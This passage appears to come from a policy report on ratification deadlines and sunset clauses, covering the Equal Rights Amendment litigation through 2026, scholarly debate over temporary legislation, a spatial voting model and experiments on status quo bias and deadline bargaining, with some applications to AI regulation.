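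### Three ratifications after the deadline

Campaigners for the Equal Rights Amendment reconsidered after the Twenty-Seventh Amendment was ratified in 1992, about two centuries after it was proposed. They reasoned that the 35 ratifications from the 1970s might still be valid, in which case only three more were needed. Three law students, Allison Held, Sheryl Herndon and Danielle Stager, published the legal case for this in a 1997 article. It argued from the fact that the deadline was in the resolving clause, while the states had ratified only the text of the amendment. Supporters came to call this approach the Three-State Strategy, according to Marshall (2026) in *EQUAL MEANS EQUAL Appeals Federal Court Ruling in Landmark Constitutional Equality Case*.

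Nevada ratified the Equal Rights Amendment in 2017, Illinois in 2018 and Virginia in January 2020. Shimabukuro reports that Nevada and Illinois, in their resolutions, both pointed to the Twenty-Seventh Amendment and to the deadline's placement in the resolving clause. They said the 1978 extension proved that a limit placed there could be disregarded, and cited *Coleman* for the view that Congress should judge late ratifications. Virginia's resolution originally used some of the same arguments, but the legislature dropped them from the final version.

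Most of these arguments are weak. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment had no deadline, so it can show that old ratifications remain valid but not that a state may ignore a deadline. Congress extended the deadline in 1978 because its members thought the proposal would otherwise die, so they were not disregarding it. *Coleman* concerned a proposal for which Congress had set no deadline. The argument based on where the deadline appears is better, and the later disputes were largely about it.

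In 1977, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that Congress could extend the deadline for the Equal Rights Amendment. Its 2020 opinion, issued three weeks before Virginia ratified, rejected that advice and said that the proposal had expired. The opinion's best evidence was that most of the ratifying states knew about the deadline. Of the 35 legislatures that ratified in the 1970s, 25 voted on measures that reproduced the whole resolution, including the deadline, and five others repeated the deadline in what they approved.

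Two years later, under President Biden, the Office of Legal Counsel issued a second opinion, *Effect of 2020 OLC Opinion on Possible Congressional Action* (2022). It left the first opinion in place but called the questions about Congress's later role "closer and more difficult" than the office had suggested, and said that Congress was free to take its own view. A legal scholar had already taken a middle position in a blog post, *The OLC on the ERA* (2020). The scholar accepted that the amendment had expired and would stay expired unless Congress acted, but denied that Congress would have to restart the process.

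Congress has not settled the matter. The House voted in March 2021 to remove the deadline. In April 2023, 51 senators voted to move a similar resolution forward, nine fewer than the Senate's rules required.

### The courts and the Archivist

Virginia, Nevada and Illinois sued the Archivist for refusing to publish the amendment. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against them in *Commonwealth of Virginia v. David S. Ferriero* (2021). The judge held that an amendment becomes law when enough states ratify it, so the Archivist's certificate is a formality and withholding it had not injured the three states. As an alternative ground, he held that their ratifications had come too late.

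All three states appealed, but Virginia withdrew before the hearing. The D.C. Circuit decided the other two states' case in *State of Illinois v. David Ferriero* (2023). They wanted a writ of mandamus, an order that makes an official perform a duty, so they had to show that their right to it was "clear and indisputable". The judges thought it plausible that Congress's power to choose the "mode" of ratification covers how states ratify and not when. But the Supreme Court had said otherwise in *Dillon*, so they could not call this indisputable.

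The states also argued that a deadline outside an amendment's text is not binding. The D.C. Circuit replied that Congress has always used the resolving clause to choose whether legislatures or conventions ratify, and the states agreed that this choice is binding. It is hard to see why a clause that can set who ratifies cannot also set when. This is a strong answer, but the court used it only to find that the states' view was not indisputable, and did not rule that the deadline was valid.

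In December 2024 the Archivist, Colleen Shogan, said that she could not legally publish the Equal Rights Amendment. On January 17, 2025, President Biden declared that it was "the law of the land". JURIST's *Biden claims Equal Rights Amendment formally added to US Constitution* (2025) noted that his statement had no legal effect, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that the National Archives stood by its refusal. If the district judge was right about the certificate, neither the President nor the Archivist could decide whether the amendment is part of the Constitution, because that depends on whether the late ratifications count.

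The question then came up in lawsuits over military draft registration, which American law requires only of men. Vikram Valame, who represented himself, argued that the Equal Rights Amendment was in force and made male-only registration unlawful. He lost in November 2025. The Ninth Circuit's *Vikram Valame v. Donald J. Trump* rejects the argument in one sentence, on the ground that three quarters of the states had not ratified the amendment by June 30, 1982, the deadline set by Congress. The judges used this extended deadline without discussing whether Congress could extend it.

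Valame then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. He pointed out in his *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that Article V lets Congress choose the mode of ratification for amendments proposed by a national convention as well as for its own. If a deadline is part of the mode, Congress could block a convention's amendment by giving the states almost no time. The word "reasonable" in *Dillon* should prevent this, but after *Coleman* it is uncertain whether a court would enforce it. The Supreme Court's docket for *Vikram Valame v. Donald J. Trump* (2026) shows that the justices refused on June 22, 2026, to hear the case, a decision that sets no precedent.

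The campaign group Equal Means Equal brought a similar suit in Massachusetts, this time with a woman whom the draft authorities had refused to register. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Means Equal v. Trump* shows that the judge dismissed the claim under the Equal Rights Amendment at a hearing in March 2026 and the rest of the case in April. The group's own account, *Update on Today's ERA Hearing* (Marshall, 2026), reports that the judge said precedent bound him. The group filed its opening brief in the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, on August 3. According to Marshall, the brief argues that Article V gives Congress no power to impose a binding deadline.

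Members of both houses introduced resolutions in March 2025 to recognize the amendment as ratified. The entry for the U.S. Senate's *A joint resolution establishing the ratification of the Equal Rights Amendment* (2025) shows no action after the resolution went to committee. No court has yet treated the amendment as part of the Constitution. The deadline has held in practice, although no appeals court has explained at any length why a limit in the resolving clause binds the states.

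### The District of Columbia amendment

Congress proposed the District of Columbia amendment in August 1978, two months before it extended the deadline for the Equal Rights Amendment. The proposal would have given Washington as many members of Congress as it would have had as a state, and a vote on future amendments. Sixteen states had ratified it when it lapsed in August 1985. Congress did not extend the deadline, no state has ratified the amendment since, and nobody has mounted a campaign to revive it comparable to the one for the Equal Rights Amendment.

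The District of Columbia Voting Rights Amendment may have lapsed quietly because its deadline was in its text. Late ratifications would have produced an amendment that was, in the Office of Legal Counsel's words, "legally inert".

Other explanations may well be better. The Equal Rights Amendment was only three states short of ratification, so a campaign in a few legislatures could hope to finish it, while the District of Columbia amendment needed 22 more states. The Equal Rights Amendment also still had a national movement behind it. Supporters of the District of Columbia amendment could instead pursue statehood for Washington, which Congress can grant by ordinary statute.

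The proposals without deadlines help separate these explanations. Nobody tried to finish ratifying the Child Labor Amendment after Congress gained the power to regulate child labor by other means, although the states still legally could. The states took up the congressional pay amendment again because voters were angry about congressional pay. In both cases, the outcome depended on whether people still wanted the amendment. The District of Columbia amendment would therefore probably have lapsed quietly even if its deadline had been only in the resolving clause.

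The deadline's placement outside the text of the Equal Rights Amendment affected what supporters could do. In 1977 the Office of Legal Counsel relied on that placement when it advised that a simple majority could extend the deadline. Nevada and Illinois cited it in their resolutions and based arguments on it in court, and Valame raised it at the Supreme Court. If the deadline had been in the text, supporters could still have argued, as Equal Means Equal does now, that Congress has no power to limit the states at all. But they would have had to persuade a court to ignore words that the states had ratified.

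The two amendments also suggest that Congress's power to move a deadline depends on where the deadline is written. Congress extended the deadline in the resolving clause by a simple majority. The only court to examine the extension closely held it invalid, but officials and later judges have continued to treat the new date, June 30, 1982, as the deadline. Congress probably cannot change a deadline in an amendment's text once states have begun to ratify, unless it proposes the amendment again. No one has tested this, because no amendment with a deadline in its text has stalled just a few states short of ratification.

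## What theories of lawmaking predict about expiry dates

Very few proposed constitutional amendments have failed only because time ran out. An expiry date on an ordinary law could matter more often, because the law's supporters must win a second vote to keep it. Some scholars expect legislators to use that vote to correct the law using what they have learned, while others expect them to renew it out of habit or to benefit lobbyists.

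### Deciding twice

The US Constitution contains an early example of a forced second vote, since it bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this limit in the *Federalist Papers*, writing that it would oblige legislators to "deliberate upon the propriety of keeping a military force on foot" and that the opposition would use each vote to alert the public. Thomas Jefferson argued that every law naturally expires after 19 years, because one generation has no right to bind the next. James Madison replied that nobody can say where one generation ends, and that fights over renewal would make the law unstable.

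Gersen recounts these arguments and finds Hamilton's plausible but unproven. Legislators may pass a temporary law more readily than a permanent one, and they may examine it less closely when they renew it. If so, a series of temporary laws could keep a bad policy going as easily as one permanent law.

Gersen argues for temporary laws mainly because they let legislators use what they learn between votes. Legislators who vote again after three years know at least as much as they did at first, so if the right policy depends on facts that were unclear at the start, they are more likely to choose it on the second vote. The gain is largest where the first decision was probably wrong. If the first decision was probably right, an expiry date mostly creates extra work and gives opponents an easy chance to end a good law.

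For this reason Gersen would make temporary laws the usual response to newly recognized risks. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example of it. After a disaster they may therefore demand more regulation than the danger justifies, and politicians find it hard to refuse. A temporary law lets politicians act at once and put off the long-term decision until the alarm has faded. Gersen was writing about terrorism, but AI is also a new risk that experts understand poorly.

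Repeated votes could also make lobbyists more honest. An industry often knows more than the legislators it lobbies, and if it misleads them, they can punish it when the law comes up for renewal. Gersen compares this to venture capital, where investors fund a company in stages and can stop if it disappoints them. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, a law and economics study, models a legislature and a lobby and finds that a temporary law can lead the lobby to reveal information that is useful when the legislature considers extending the law.

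Gersen's main case study gives this idea little support. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers asked the federal government to share their losses from any future terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to do so for three years. Industry representatives said terrorism was different from hurricanes because insurers had a century of data for pricing hurricane risk. But insurers had spent years asking Congress for much the same help with natural disasters, which received little attention in the hearings. Gersen admits that the episode is "something of an embarrassment" for the theory. Congress did change the program when it renewed the law in 2005, raising the level of losses at which the program would pay.

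### Who gains power

An expiry date also lets one Congress decide what a later Congress must spend its time on. Gersen cites a study in which about 56 percent of committee chairs in 1992 found that expiring laws significantly constrained their agendas. But the expiry date also gives the later Congress an easier chance to change the policy, so a majority that expects to lose power soon should be wary of putting one on a law it cares about.

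Gersen divides the political effort a law requires into the effort of passing it and the effort of defending it afterwards. A temporary law takes more effort than a permanent one in the year it expires, because its supporters have to pass it again. It may take less before then, since opponents have little reason to fight for repeal in the second year of a law that ends in the third. Whether a temporary or a permanent law takes more effort in total depends on the length of the term and how hard each vote is to win.

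Expiry dates more clearly shift power from the executive to Congress. If an agency uses a permanent law in a way that Congress dislikes, Congress can correct the agency only by passing a new law, which the President may veto. If the agency's power expires, the President needs Congress to renew it. Gersen therefore expects more temporary laws when different parties control Congress and the presidency.

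Adler and Walker (2020), in *Delegation and Time*, start from the same imbalance. They worry that an agency may use a broad power granted years ago for something that the Congress of the time never considered, or that today's Congress would not approve. Courts offer little protection because they ask whether Congress gave away too much power, not how long ago it did so. Even on that ground, the Supreme Court had struck down only two or three grants of power by 2020, all in the 1930s. Adler and Walker think congressional inaction has made the problem worse. Agencies stretch old laws to cover new problems, and Congress tends to act in bursts after a crisis, when it hands out broad powers before working out what to do with them.

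They propose that Congress vote regularly on whether to reauthorize the laws that agencies enforce. In some fields, Congress would need a sunset clause to guarantee the vote, but they accept that in others compulsory renewal may do more harm than good. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, describes a similar use of sunset reviews in American states, where they make the legislature's threat to overrule an agency more credible.

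The argument applies well to a technology that changes as fast as AI. But a sunset clause is a crude way to stop an unexpected use of power, because it also ends the expected uses. Congress could write a narrower clause that ends only the agency's power to make new rules and leaves its existing rules in force.

### The case against expiry dates

Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argues for the opposite presumption. Congress can already correct a permanent law by amending or repealing it. In 1993, for example, it wrote into law a ban on the entry of foreigners with HIV, and in 2008 it lifted the ban because scientists had come to agree that such travel posed little health risk. That repeal took fifteen years, so correcting a permanent law can be slow.

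Kysar doubts that legislators would do better with a date. To choose a good one, they would have to predict when the law will start to do more harm than good, and a wrong guess would either end a useful law or keep a harmful one until the date arrives. This objection seems too strong. A date can be useful even if it doesn't match the moment a law becomes harmful, just as a yearly medical checkup is useful to someone who doesn't know when they will fall ill. The harder problem is that legislators may not use the new information at all. Kysar expects many of them to follow the views they already held or the wishes of the interest groups that lobby them.

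The psychology of risk can also be an argument against expiry dates. People discount evidence that contradicts their beliefs, tolerate dangers they already live with, and give immediate burdens more weight than later harms. Kysar points out that lawmakers took decades to regulate lead, asbestos and cigarettes. If the public underestimates a risk, the first law will probably be too weak, and an expiry date makes it weaker still. People disagree about whether the public overestimates or underestimates the risks of AI, so the psychology of risk can't settle whether AI laws should expire.

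Gersen and Kysar agree that an expiry date can distort the evidence it was meant to produce. People rush to claim a temporary tax break, which makes it look more effective than a permanent one would be. Firms put off expensive changes if they expect a regulation to end soon, which makes it look less effective. Legislators may then extend a benefit that deserved to lapse and drop a regulation that would have worked. Gersen concludes that legislators learn more from temporary laws when the new information comes from outside the law's own operation, for instance from scientific research. Research on what AI models can do would be such a source, while data on how firms comply with a two-year rule would be less reliable.

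#### Lobbying

Kysar also expects expiry dates to increase lobbying. When legislators threaten an industry, a threat to let a law expire is more believable than a threat to repeal a permanent one, because expiry requires no action and repeal is hard work. Lobbyists gain a steady source of income, and one said of expiring tax breaks that "you know you always have someone who will help pay the mortgage".

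Gersen argues that an industry will pay less for a law that lasts a shorter time. Suppose a law is worth $1 million a year to an industry, which values each year's benefit at 90 percent of the previous year's. A permanent law is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or $10 million, while a five-year law is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656, or about $4.1 million. In this simple case, an industry that bought five years at a time forever would spread out its payments but still pay a total of $10 million in today's money.

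Kysar replies that campaign finance laws limit how much a legislator can collect at once, so legislators gain from spreading the payments out. This is a reasonable point. The calculation also leaves out the cost of organizing a campaign every five years. But laws that cost less to obtain may allow smaller groups to compete. Gersen is unsure whether this would do more good than harm.

A renewed law can also gain supporters over time. Eyal-Cohen (2021), in *Unintended Legislative Inertia*, traces a large public subsidy that began as a local fix for a temporary problem, grew in scope and size, and became extremely hard to repeal. If this is common, an expiry date will not reliably free legislators from the constraints of past decisions, although Eyal-Cohen thinks careful design could help.

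#### Budgets and planning

Many American expiry dates have more to do with budget rules than with uncertainty. Official estimates count a law's cost over a fixed period, often ten years. In Kysar's example, Congress may spend no more than $10 billion on tax cuts over ten years, and it wants a cut that costs $2 billion a year. A permanent cut would cost $20 billion over the ten years, so Congress would have to halve it. A full-size cut that expires after five years would cost $10 billion and stay within the limit, even if everyone expects Congress to renew it.

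George Yin, a tax scholar, has defended temporary laws because Congress must count their cost again at each renewal, whereas the official estimate for a permanent law leaves out costs after the tenth year. Kysar answers that Congress changes the budget rules when they become inconvenient. In 2010, for example, it passed a budget law that treated many expiring tax cuts as if they would continue, so legislators did not have to find money to extend them.

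The budget objection applies mainly to taxes and spending. Most duties on AI developers cost the government little, so legislators have less reason to use an expiry date to hide their cost. Kysar's objection that expiry dates disrupt planning applies better to AI rules. In 2007, for example, General Electric warned its investors that a valuable tax provision was due to expire the next year and had been due to expire four times before.

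Even Kysar would relax the presumption against temporary laws in emergencies and for real experiments. An expiry date can then help legislators agree quickly and provide a check on a law they wrote in a hurry. Kysar and Gersen therefore disagree less about new technology than about taxes. Both would accept an expiry date on an AI law that Congress passed in haste or as a trial.

Expiry dates may also win over opponents, as ratification deadlines can. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) tested whether a sunset clause raises support among American adults.

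### What the law returns to

Whether legislators renew a law depends partly on what they will get if they don't. In a simple model, every possible law on a subject lies on a line from 0 to 10, where 0 is no regulation and 10 is the strictest. Each legislator has a preferred point and likes a law less the further it lies from that point. The median legislator, who has as many colleagues on one side as on the other, is at 5 and makes the proposals. Legislators at 3 and 7 can each block a proposal, but they accept any that leaves them no worse off.

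Suppose an earlier legislature passed a permanent law at 6. The median legislator wants to move it to 5, but the legislator at 7 blocks the change because it would put the law two steps away instead of one. The law stays at 6.

If the law expires and policy reverts to 0, policy will be three steps from the legislator at 3 and seven steps from the legislator at 7 unless a new law passes. A new law at 5 is two steps from each of them, so both accept it, and the median legislator gets the law that could not pass when the old law was permanent.

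The result is different if the reversion point is 4, perhaps because an older, milder law comes back into force. The legislator at 3 is one step from that point, two from a new law at 5 and three from the expiring law at 6, so that legislator blocks both and policy reverts to 4. The median legislator and everyone on the stricter side, who together form a majority, would have preferred a new law at 5.

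| Legal position at the deadline | What happens | Final law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent law at 6, no deadline | The legislator at 7 blocks any reduction | 6 |
| Law expires and reverts to 0 | Both blocking legislators accept a new law | 5 |
| Law expires and reverts to 2 | The legislator at 3 accepts nothing stricter than 4 | 4 |
| Law expires and reverts to 4 | The legislator at 3 blocks any new law above 4 | 4 |

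A new law is likely when nearly everyone dislikes the reversion point, which is the policy that takes effect if legislators pass nothing. The existing law is likely to lapse when a legislator who can block renewal prefers the reversion point. This can surprise people who want an expiry date to remove a rule, because legislators may renew a rule that few of them like if the alternative is very bad.

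The same line helps explain Adler and Walker's worry about agencies. Suppose the person at 7 is the President, and an agency has used an old law to move policy to 7. The President can veto any bill that moves it back. If the agency's power expires and the law reverts to 0, the President will accept a new law at 5 rather than lose the power.

A legislature's rules determine who can block a bill. In the US Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to move forward, so 41 opponents can stop one. The President can also block a bill with a veto. Political scientists call the people whose votes decide the outcome "pivotal". Jason Oh, in *The pivotal politics of temporary legislation* (2015), applies this idea to laws that expire. Oh argues that judging a temporary law requires understanding how uncertain its renewal is, because its effects depend on both whether legislators renew it and whether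 well-informed people expect them to. A company that counts the likely votes and expects renewal will treat a two-year law much like a permanent one.

Lawmakers can choose voting rules that make renewal harder. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed that emergency powers should lapse unless Congress renewed them every two months by increasingly large majorities. On the line, each increase in the required majority gives a blocking vote to someone further from the center, so renewal fails over a wider range of reversion points. Kysar worries that such votes would take up too much of the legislature's time.

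Kysar also uses the reversion point to argue that expiry dates can give old majorities too much influence. Congress had repealed the estate tax for 2010 only, after which the tax was due to return with an exemption of $1 million. In Kysar's hypothetical, most members come to prefer an exemption of $3.5 million, but procedural obstacles stop them from passing it. The tax set by an earlier Congress then returns, although these members like it less than the repeal, which would have stayed in force if it had been permanent.

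Temporary preemption of state AI laws would work similarly. The state laws would return when the preemption lapsed, so a legislator who liked them would have a reason to block renewal.

Dziuda and Loeper (2010) study legislators who bargain repeatedly while their preferences change. If each agreement stays in force until they reach another, they bargain harder, because any concession becomes the starting point for the next negotiation. Even legislators who want nearly the same thing can act as if they strongly disagreed, and very patient ones may never reach an agreement. Under mild conditions, they are better off with an automatic sunset that always returns the law to the same fixed point. A legislator might therefore accept a strict AI rule for two years but refuse a permanent one. But the sunset's benefit depends on that fixed point, and a law may not have one if it reverts to whatever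 rules courts, states or earlier legislatures have left in place.

Legislators could also avoid the second vote by passing laws that adjust automatically according to measures set in advance, as US tax brackets rise with inflation. Kysar (2019) prefers this approach in *Dynamic Legislation*. During the debate on the 2017 tax bill, some members of Congress proposed that its tax cuts should shrink automatically if the economy grew too slowly. Such laws need no renewal, so they have no reversion point to fight over, but somebody has to find a good measure at the start. For example, an AI law could raise its computing-power threshold by a formula, but the formula would stop working well if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

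### A test for when an expiry date helps

These theories disagree mainly about how well legislators can tell outdated rules from sound ones when the date arrives. A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. It uses five quantities:

- p is the chance that the rule is outdated by the expiry date.
- b is the chance that legislators renew an outdated rule.
- g is the chance that they renew a sound rule.
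- L is the harm of keeping an outdated rule.
- G is the harm of losing a sound rule.

Assume for now that if the rule were permanent, nobody would repeal it during the period. An expiry date then does good when the rule is outdated and legislators let it lapse, which has a probability of p(1 − b) and avoids a harm of L. It does damage when the rule is sound and legislators fail to renew it, which has a probability of (1 − p)(1 − g) and causes a harm of G. The expiry date helps on average if

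p(1 − b)L > (1 − p)(1 − g)G.

Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the rule is outdated. The table works out three cases with invented numbers.

| Case | b | g | L | G | Harm avoided | Harm caused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legislators renew almost everything | 0.9 | 0.95 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 3 |
| Legislators usually spot outdated rules | 0.3 | 0.95 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 3 |
| The same, but losing a sound rule is ten times worse | 0.3 | 0.95 | 100 | 1,000 | 28 | 30 |

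If legislators renew almost everything, an expiry date barely helps. If they usually spot outdated rules, as Gersen hopes, it helps a great deal. But when a sound rule prevents something very harmful, an expiry date may do more harm than good even if legislators judge well. In the last case, they fail to renew only one sound rule in twenty, and the net effect is still slightly harmful. That case could easily apply to a safeguard against a rare catastrophe, but probably not to a paperwork requirement.

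Equivalently, the expiry date helps if (1 − b)/(1 − g) is greater than (1 − p)G/(pL). The left side is how many times as likely an outdated rule is to lapse as a sound one. With equal harms and p at 0.4, an outdated rule must be more than 1.5 times as likely to lapse. When G is 1,000, it must be more than 15 times as likely, and in the last row of the table it is only 14 times as likely.

If legislators ignore a rule's quality, b and g are equal. When the harms are also equal, the expiry date helps only if the rule is more likely to be outdated than sound. A frightening reversion point is of limited use for the same reason, since it makes legislators renew more rules of both kinds but doesn't help them tell the two apart.

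Renewal rates alone cannot show whether expiry dates on laws help. In the first row of the table, legislators renew 93 percent of rules overall. If they instead renewed outdated and sound rules at that same rate, the total would be the same, but the expiry date would avoid a harm of 2.8 and cause a harm of 4.2. To know whether it helped, somebody would have to judge which rules deserved to survive.

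#### If legislators might repeal a permanent rule

The assumption that nobody would repeal a permanent rule favors expiry dates, and Kysar's HIV example shows that it is sometimes false. Let r be the chance that legislators would repeal an outdated permanent rule during the period, and s the chance that they would repeal a sound one. The expiry date now helps if

p(1 − b − r)L > (1 − p)(1 − g − s)G.

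Suppose legislators would never repeal a sound rule, so that s is zero. In the case where they renew almost everything, the expiry date stops helping once r reaches 2.5 percent. If r is above 10 percent, an outdated rule is more likely to survive with an expiry date than without one. This could happen if opponents waited for the deadline instead of seeking repeal and then lost the renewal vote. In the case where legislators usually spot outdated rules, the expiry date stops helping only once r reaches 62.5 percent.

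A new majority may also repeal a sound permanent rule. If legislators would repeal 5 percent of sound permanent rules and fail to renew 5 percent of sound expiring ones, expiry dates cause no extra loss. An expiry date therefore adds less risk to a safeguard if its opponents are already strong enough to repeal it.

The calculation still leaves out the legislators' time, the lobbying and the disruption to planning that Kysar describes. These burdens belong on the right-hand side, where they would have to exceed only 1 to cancel the benefit in the first row of the table, but 25 to cancel it in the second. The calculation also treats renewal as a choice between keeping the old rule and losing it. If legislators use the deadline to update an outdated rule, they avoid some of the harm of keeping it without losing the protection it still gives.

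## Experiments on expiry dates and deadlines

Whether an expiry date improves a law depends largely on what legislators do when the date arrives. The one experiment on sunset clauses described here tested an earlier question, whether people are more willing to support a law if it will expire. Two older lines of research are indirectly relevant to the decision at expiry. One measures how strongly people favor an option because it already exists, and the other studies how people bargain when time is running out.

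### Support for temporary laws

In the fall of 2019, Underhill and Ayres asked 1,639 American adults to rate their support for a proposed law on a seven-point scale. Each participant read about one randomly chosen law, which aimed either to reduce deaths from drug overdoses or to improve the health of people on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes or disabilities.

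The laws came in liberal, conservative and neutral versions. The liberal ones let people use drugs legally in places with medical help, or extended Medicaid to more people, including some undocumented migrants. The conservative ones raised the penalties for drug possession, or made many people on Medicaid work or volunteer. The neutral ones trained police officers and paramedics to deal with overdoses, or gave people on Medicaid more information about their benefits.

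A third of the participants read about a law with no end date. Another third read that the law would expire in five years unless Congress renewed it. The rest read about a "conditional" sunset, under which it would expire after five years unless the federal health department certified that the law had worked. Both sunset groups learned that the old rules would return if the law expired.

Neither clause raised support overall. Compared with no end date, a standard sunset changed average support by less than 0.01 points and a conditional sunset by 0.06 points. But the clauses raised support for the conservative laws. The table shows average support among participants who called themselves liberal or conservative.

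| Participants | Law | No end date | Standard sunset | Conditional sunset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberals | Conservative | 2.70 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Liberals | Liberal | 5.24 | 4.92 | 5.19 |
| Conservatives | Liberal | 3.92 | 3.74 | 3.84 |
| Conservatives | Conservative | 4.48 | 4.88 | 5.08 |

Liberals' support for conservative laws rose by about 0.6 points with either clause but stayed below 4, the middle of the scale, so on average they still opposed the laws. Conservatives' support for liberal laws did not rise.

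Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect because liberals made concessions and got none in return. They don't suggest that conservatives meant to trick anyone. But if legislators respond as these participants did, frequent use of sunset clauses would help conservative bills pass more than it helped liberal ones, and the law would gradually become more conservative.

### Why only one side moved

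Underhill and Ayres had expected both sides to respond equally, so they looked for explanations only after they had the results. Most did not hold up well:

- Liberals gave the laws' goals a higher priority, 3.68 against 3.34 on a five-point scale, and so may have cared more about trying whatever might work. Adjusting for this left the pattern largely in place.
- Liberals trusted scientific results more, but this did not predict their support for the laws.
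- Liberals more often lived in states where the other party controlled the legislature, which might have accustomed them to compromise. This made no difference either.
- Conservatives might have held more extreme views and so been harder to move. In fact the liberals in the sample were slightly more extreme.

A more promising explanation is that conservatives did not believe the law would end. Among participants whose law had a sunset clause, conservatives thought it more likely that Congress would keep the law even if research found it ineffective (3.60 against 2.93 on the seven-point scale). Someone who expects renewal regardless has little reason to accept a law because it is temporary. Liberals may also have expected their own party to be in power when the law expired, but the survey had no question about that.

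As the bottom row of the table shows, conservatives also rated conservative laws higher when they had a sunset clause, although the increase was only marginally significant. The clause may therefore have made these particular laws more acceptable to everyone, rather than showing that liberals are more willing to compromise. There were only two conservative laws, and both imposed burdens on people who were poor or used drugs. An expiry date could reassure people about any harsh measure, whichever party proposes it.

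The asymmetry may also be partly due to chance. The liberals' shift under a standard sunset exceeded the conservatives' by about 0.7 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors, of about −0.2 to 1.7. The groups were small, with only 58 to 68 conservatives reading each version of the liberal laws. Underhill and Ayres also ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they say the subgroup results need replication.

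Their participants were online workers, not legislators, and 77 percent had a four-year degree. Legislators know from experience how often Congress renews expiring laws, and they may want a sunset clause for other reasons, such as making a tax cut look cheaper. Fagan and Bilgel found that bills with time limits passed more often in one Congress, but a time limit could help a bill pass without making its opponents like it any better.

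Both kinds of sunset clause made participants think Congress was less likely to keep a law that had proved ineffective. People evidently expect an expiry date to lead to some reconsideration, though the experiment could not test whether they are right.

### The pull of the existing option

The case for expiry dates assumes that rules survive partly because they are already in place. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, tested this with 486 unpaid students, mostly in business, who answered a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. Some read a neutral version that presented all the options as new, and others read a version in which one option was the current arrangement.

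In one question, students chose how a highway safety commission should divide its research budget between cars and roads. When no division was already in place, 18 percent chose to spend 70 percent of the money on cars. That share rose to 52 percent when this division was the commission's current policy, and was 16 percent when the current policy was some other division. The effect was weaker for the other divisions on offer.

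Across the questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted a line to the results. If N is the share of people who choose an option when all the options are new, the share who choose it when it already exists is about

0.177 + 0.83N.

An option that half the students would choose if none were already in place therefore gets about 59 percent when it is the status quo. Unpopular options gain the most. An option with 10 percent support rises to 26 percent, while one with 90 percent support rises only to about 92 percent.

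If the same line described legislators voting on whether to keep a rule, the rule would win a majority as long as at least 39 percent of them would choose it when deciding for the first time. The bias would save rules with between 39 and 50 percent support, but not rules that almost nobody wanted. This is only an illustration, because students answering a questionnaire have no voters, lobbyists or party leaders to think about. Samuelson and Zeckhauser give a similar example about elections and call it a metaphor. They expect the bias to be stronger in real life, where people have lived with a choice and may have defended it in public.

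Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions in two experiments with 311 and 316 Americans, after publishing their plans. They found the bias in three of the four. It was strongest in the safety budget question, the only one about public policy. Presenting a division of the budget as the current policy multiplied the odds of people choosing it by at least 2.4. They also judged the original experiment too small, because it had, on average, a 57 percent chance of detecting effects of the size it found.

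The question that failed to replicate was about the color of a new car. Xiao and colleagues point out that changing the color costs nothing and the result is certain, whereas people may imagine hidden drawbacks to changing a budget or a job. People may also take it as a good sign that someone chose the current option earlier. Some apparent bias may therefore be sensible caution, and legislators who keep an old rule for such reasons aren't necessarily making a mistake.

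#### When the existing rule is no longer the default

Legislators cannot keep a rule with an expiry date by doing nothing. Psychologists distinguish status quo bias from omission bias, a preference for inaction over action, and Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that the two operate independently. Under a sunset clause, status quo bias would favor renewing the law, while omission bias would favor letting it lapse.

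In the safety budget question, the current policy was also the default if the commission changed nothing. Two of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's other questions come closer to a renewal, because the old choice did not continue automatically and the students had to decide again.

In one experiment, students acted as a water commissioner during a drought and divided the supply between a town and its farmers. They had detailed figures on demand and knew how much the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought. Nothing obliged them to follow the earlier decision, but they gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the earlier amount was 100,000, and 200,000 when it was 300,000.

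In the other, students chose an airline's fleet for one year and then for the next, after the economic forecast had changed. Switching was free. Of the 23 students who saw a bad forecast first, 43 percent leased the larger fleet. Of the 28 who had already chosen a fleet under a good forecast, 57 percent did so when the forecast turned bad. The second group seem not to have fully adjusted to the new forecast, although with so few students chance could easily explain the difference.

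The water question is the better evidence. It suggests that people who are forced to decide again partly reconsider and partly repeat their first decision. A legislature that has to renew an AI law might likewise start from the old computing-power threshold and adjust it too little.

### Agreement at the last minute

A deadline could also fail because legislators leave the renewal until the last days and then either extend the law in a hurry or let it lapse by accident. In 1988 Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker reported bargaining experiments in which agreements bunched near the end of the time allowed. This bunching persisted when they varied the terms of the bargaining, more reliably than other features of the results did. Williams (1983) found a similar pattern in one sample of court cases, where 70 percent settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13 percent on the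 day of the trial.

Karagözoğlu and Kocher (2019), in *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, built on the 1988 design. At a Turkish university, 360 students took a general knowledge quiz and then bargained in anonymous pairs over a salary budget, each playing the head of a department. They learned that in the past the better performer had received two thirds of the money, so the better performer could appeal to precedent and the other to equality. They could exchange offers and messages freely, but if they had not agreed when time ran out, both got nothing from the bargaining.

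| Time allowed | Pairs that failed to agree |
| --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 4.5% |
| 90 seconds | 31.4% |
| 45 seconds | 38.1% |

Even the pairs with less time made several offers and counter-offers, so they were not just too slow at typing. Their opening proposals and concessions were similar to those of the pairs with more time. Time pressure did more damage when the two first proposals were far apart, so a longer period seems to have helped the pairs who disagreed most. Under severe time pressure, the pairs that reached an agreement often reached it much closer to the deadline.

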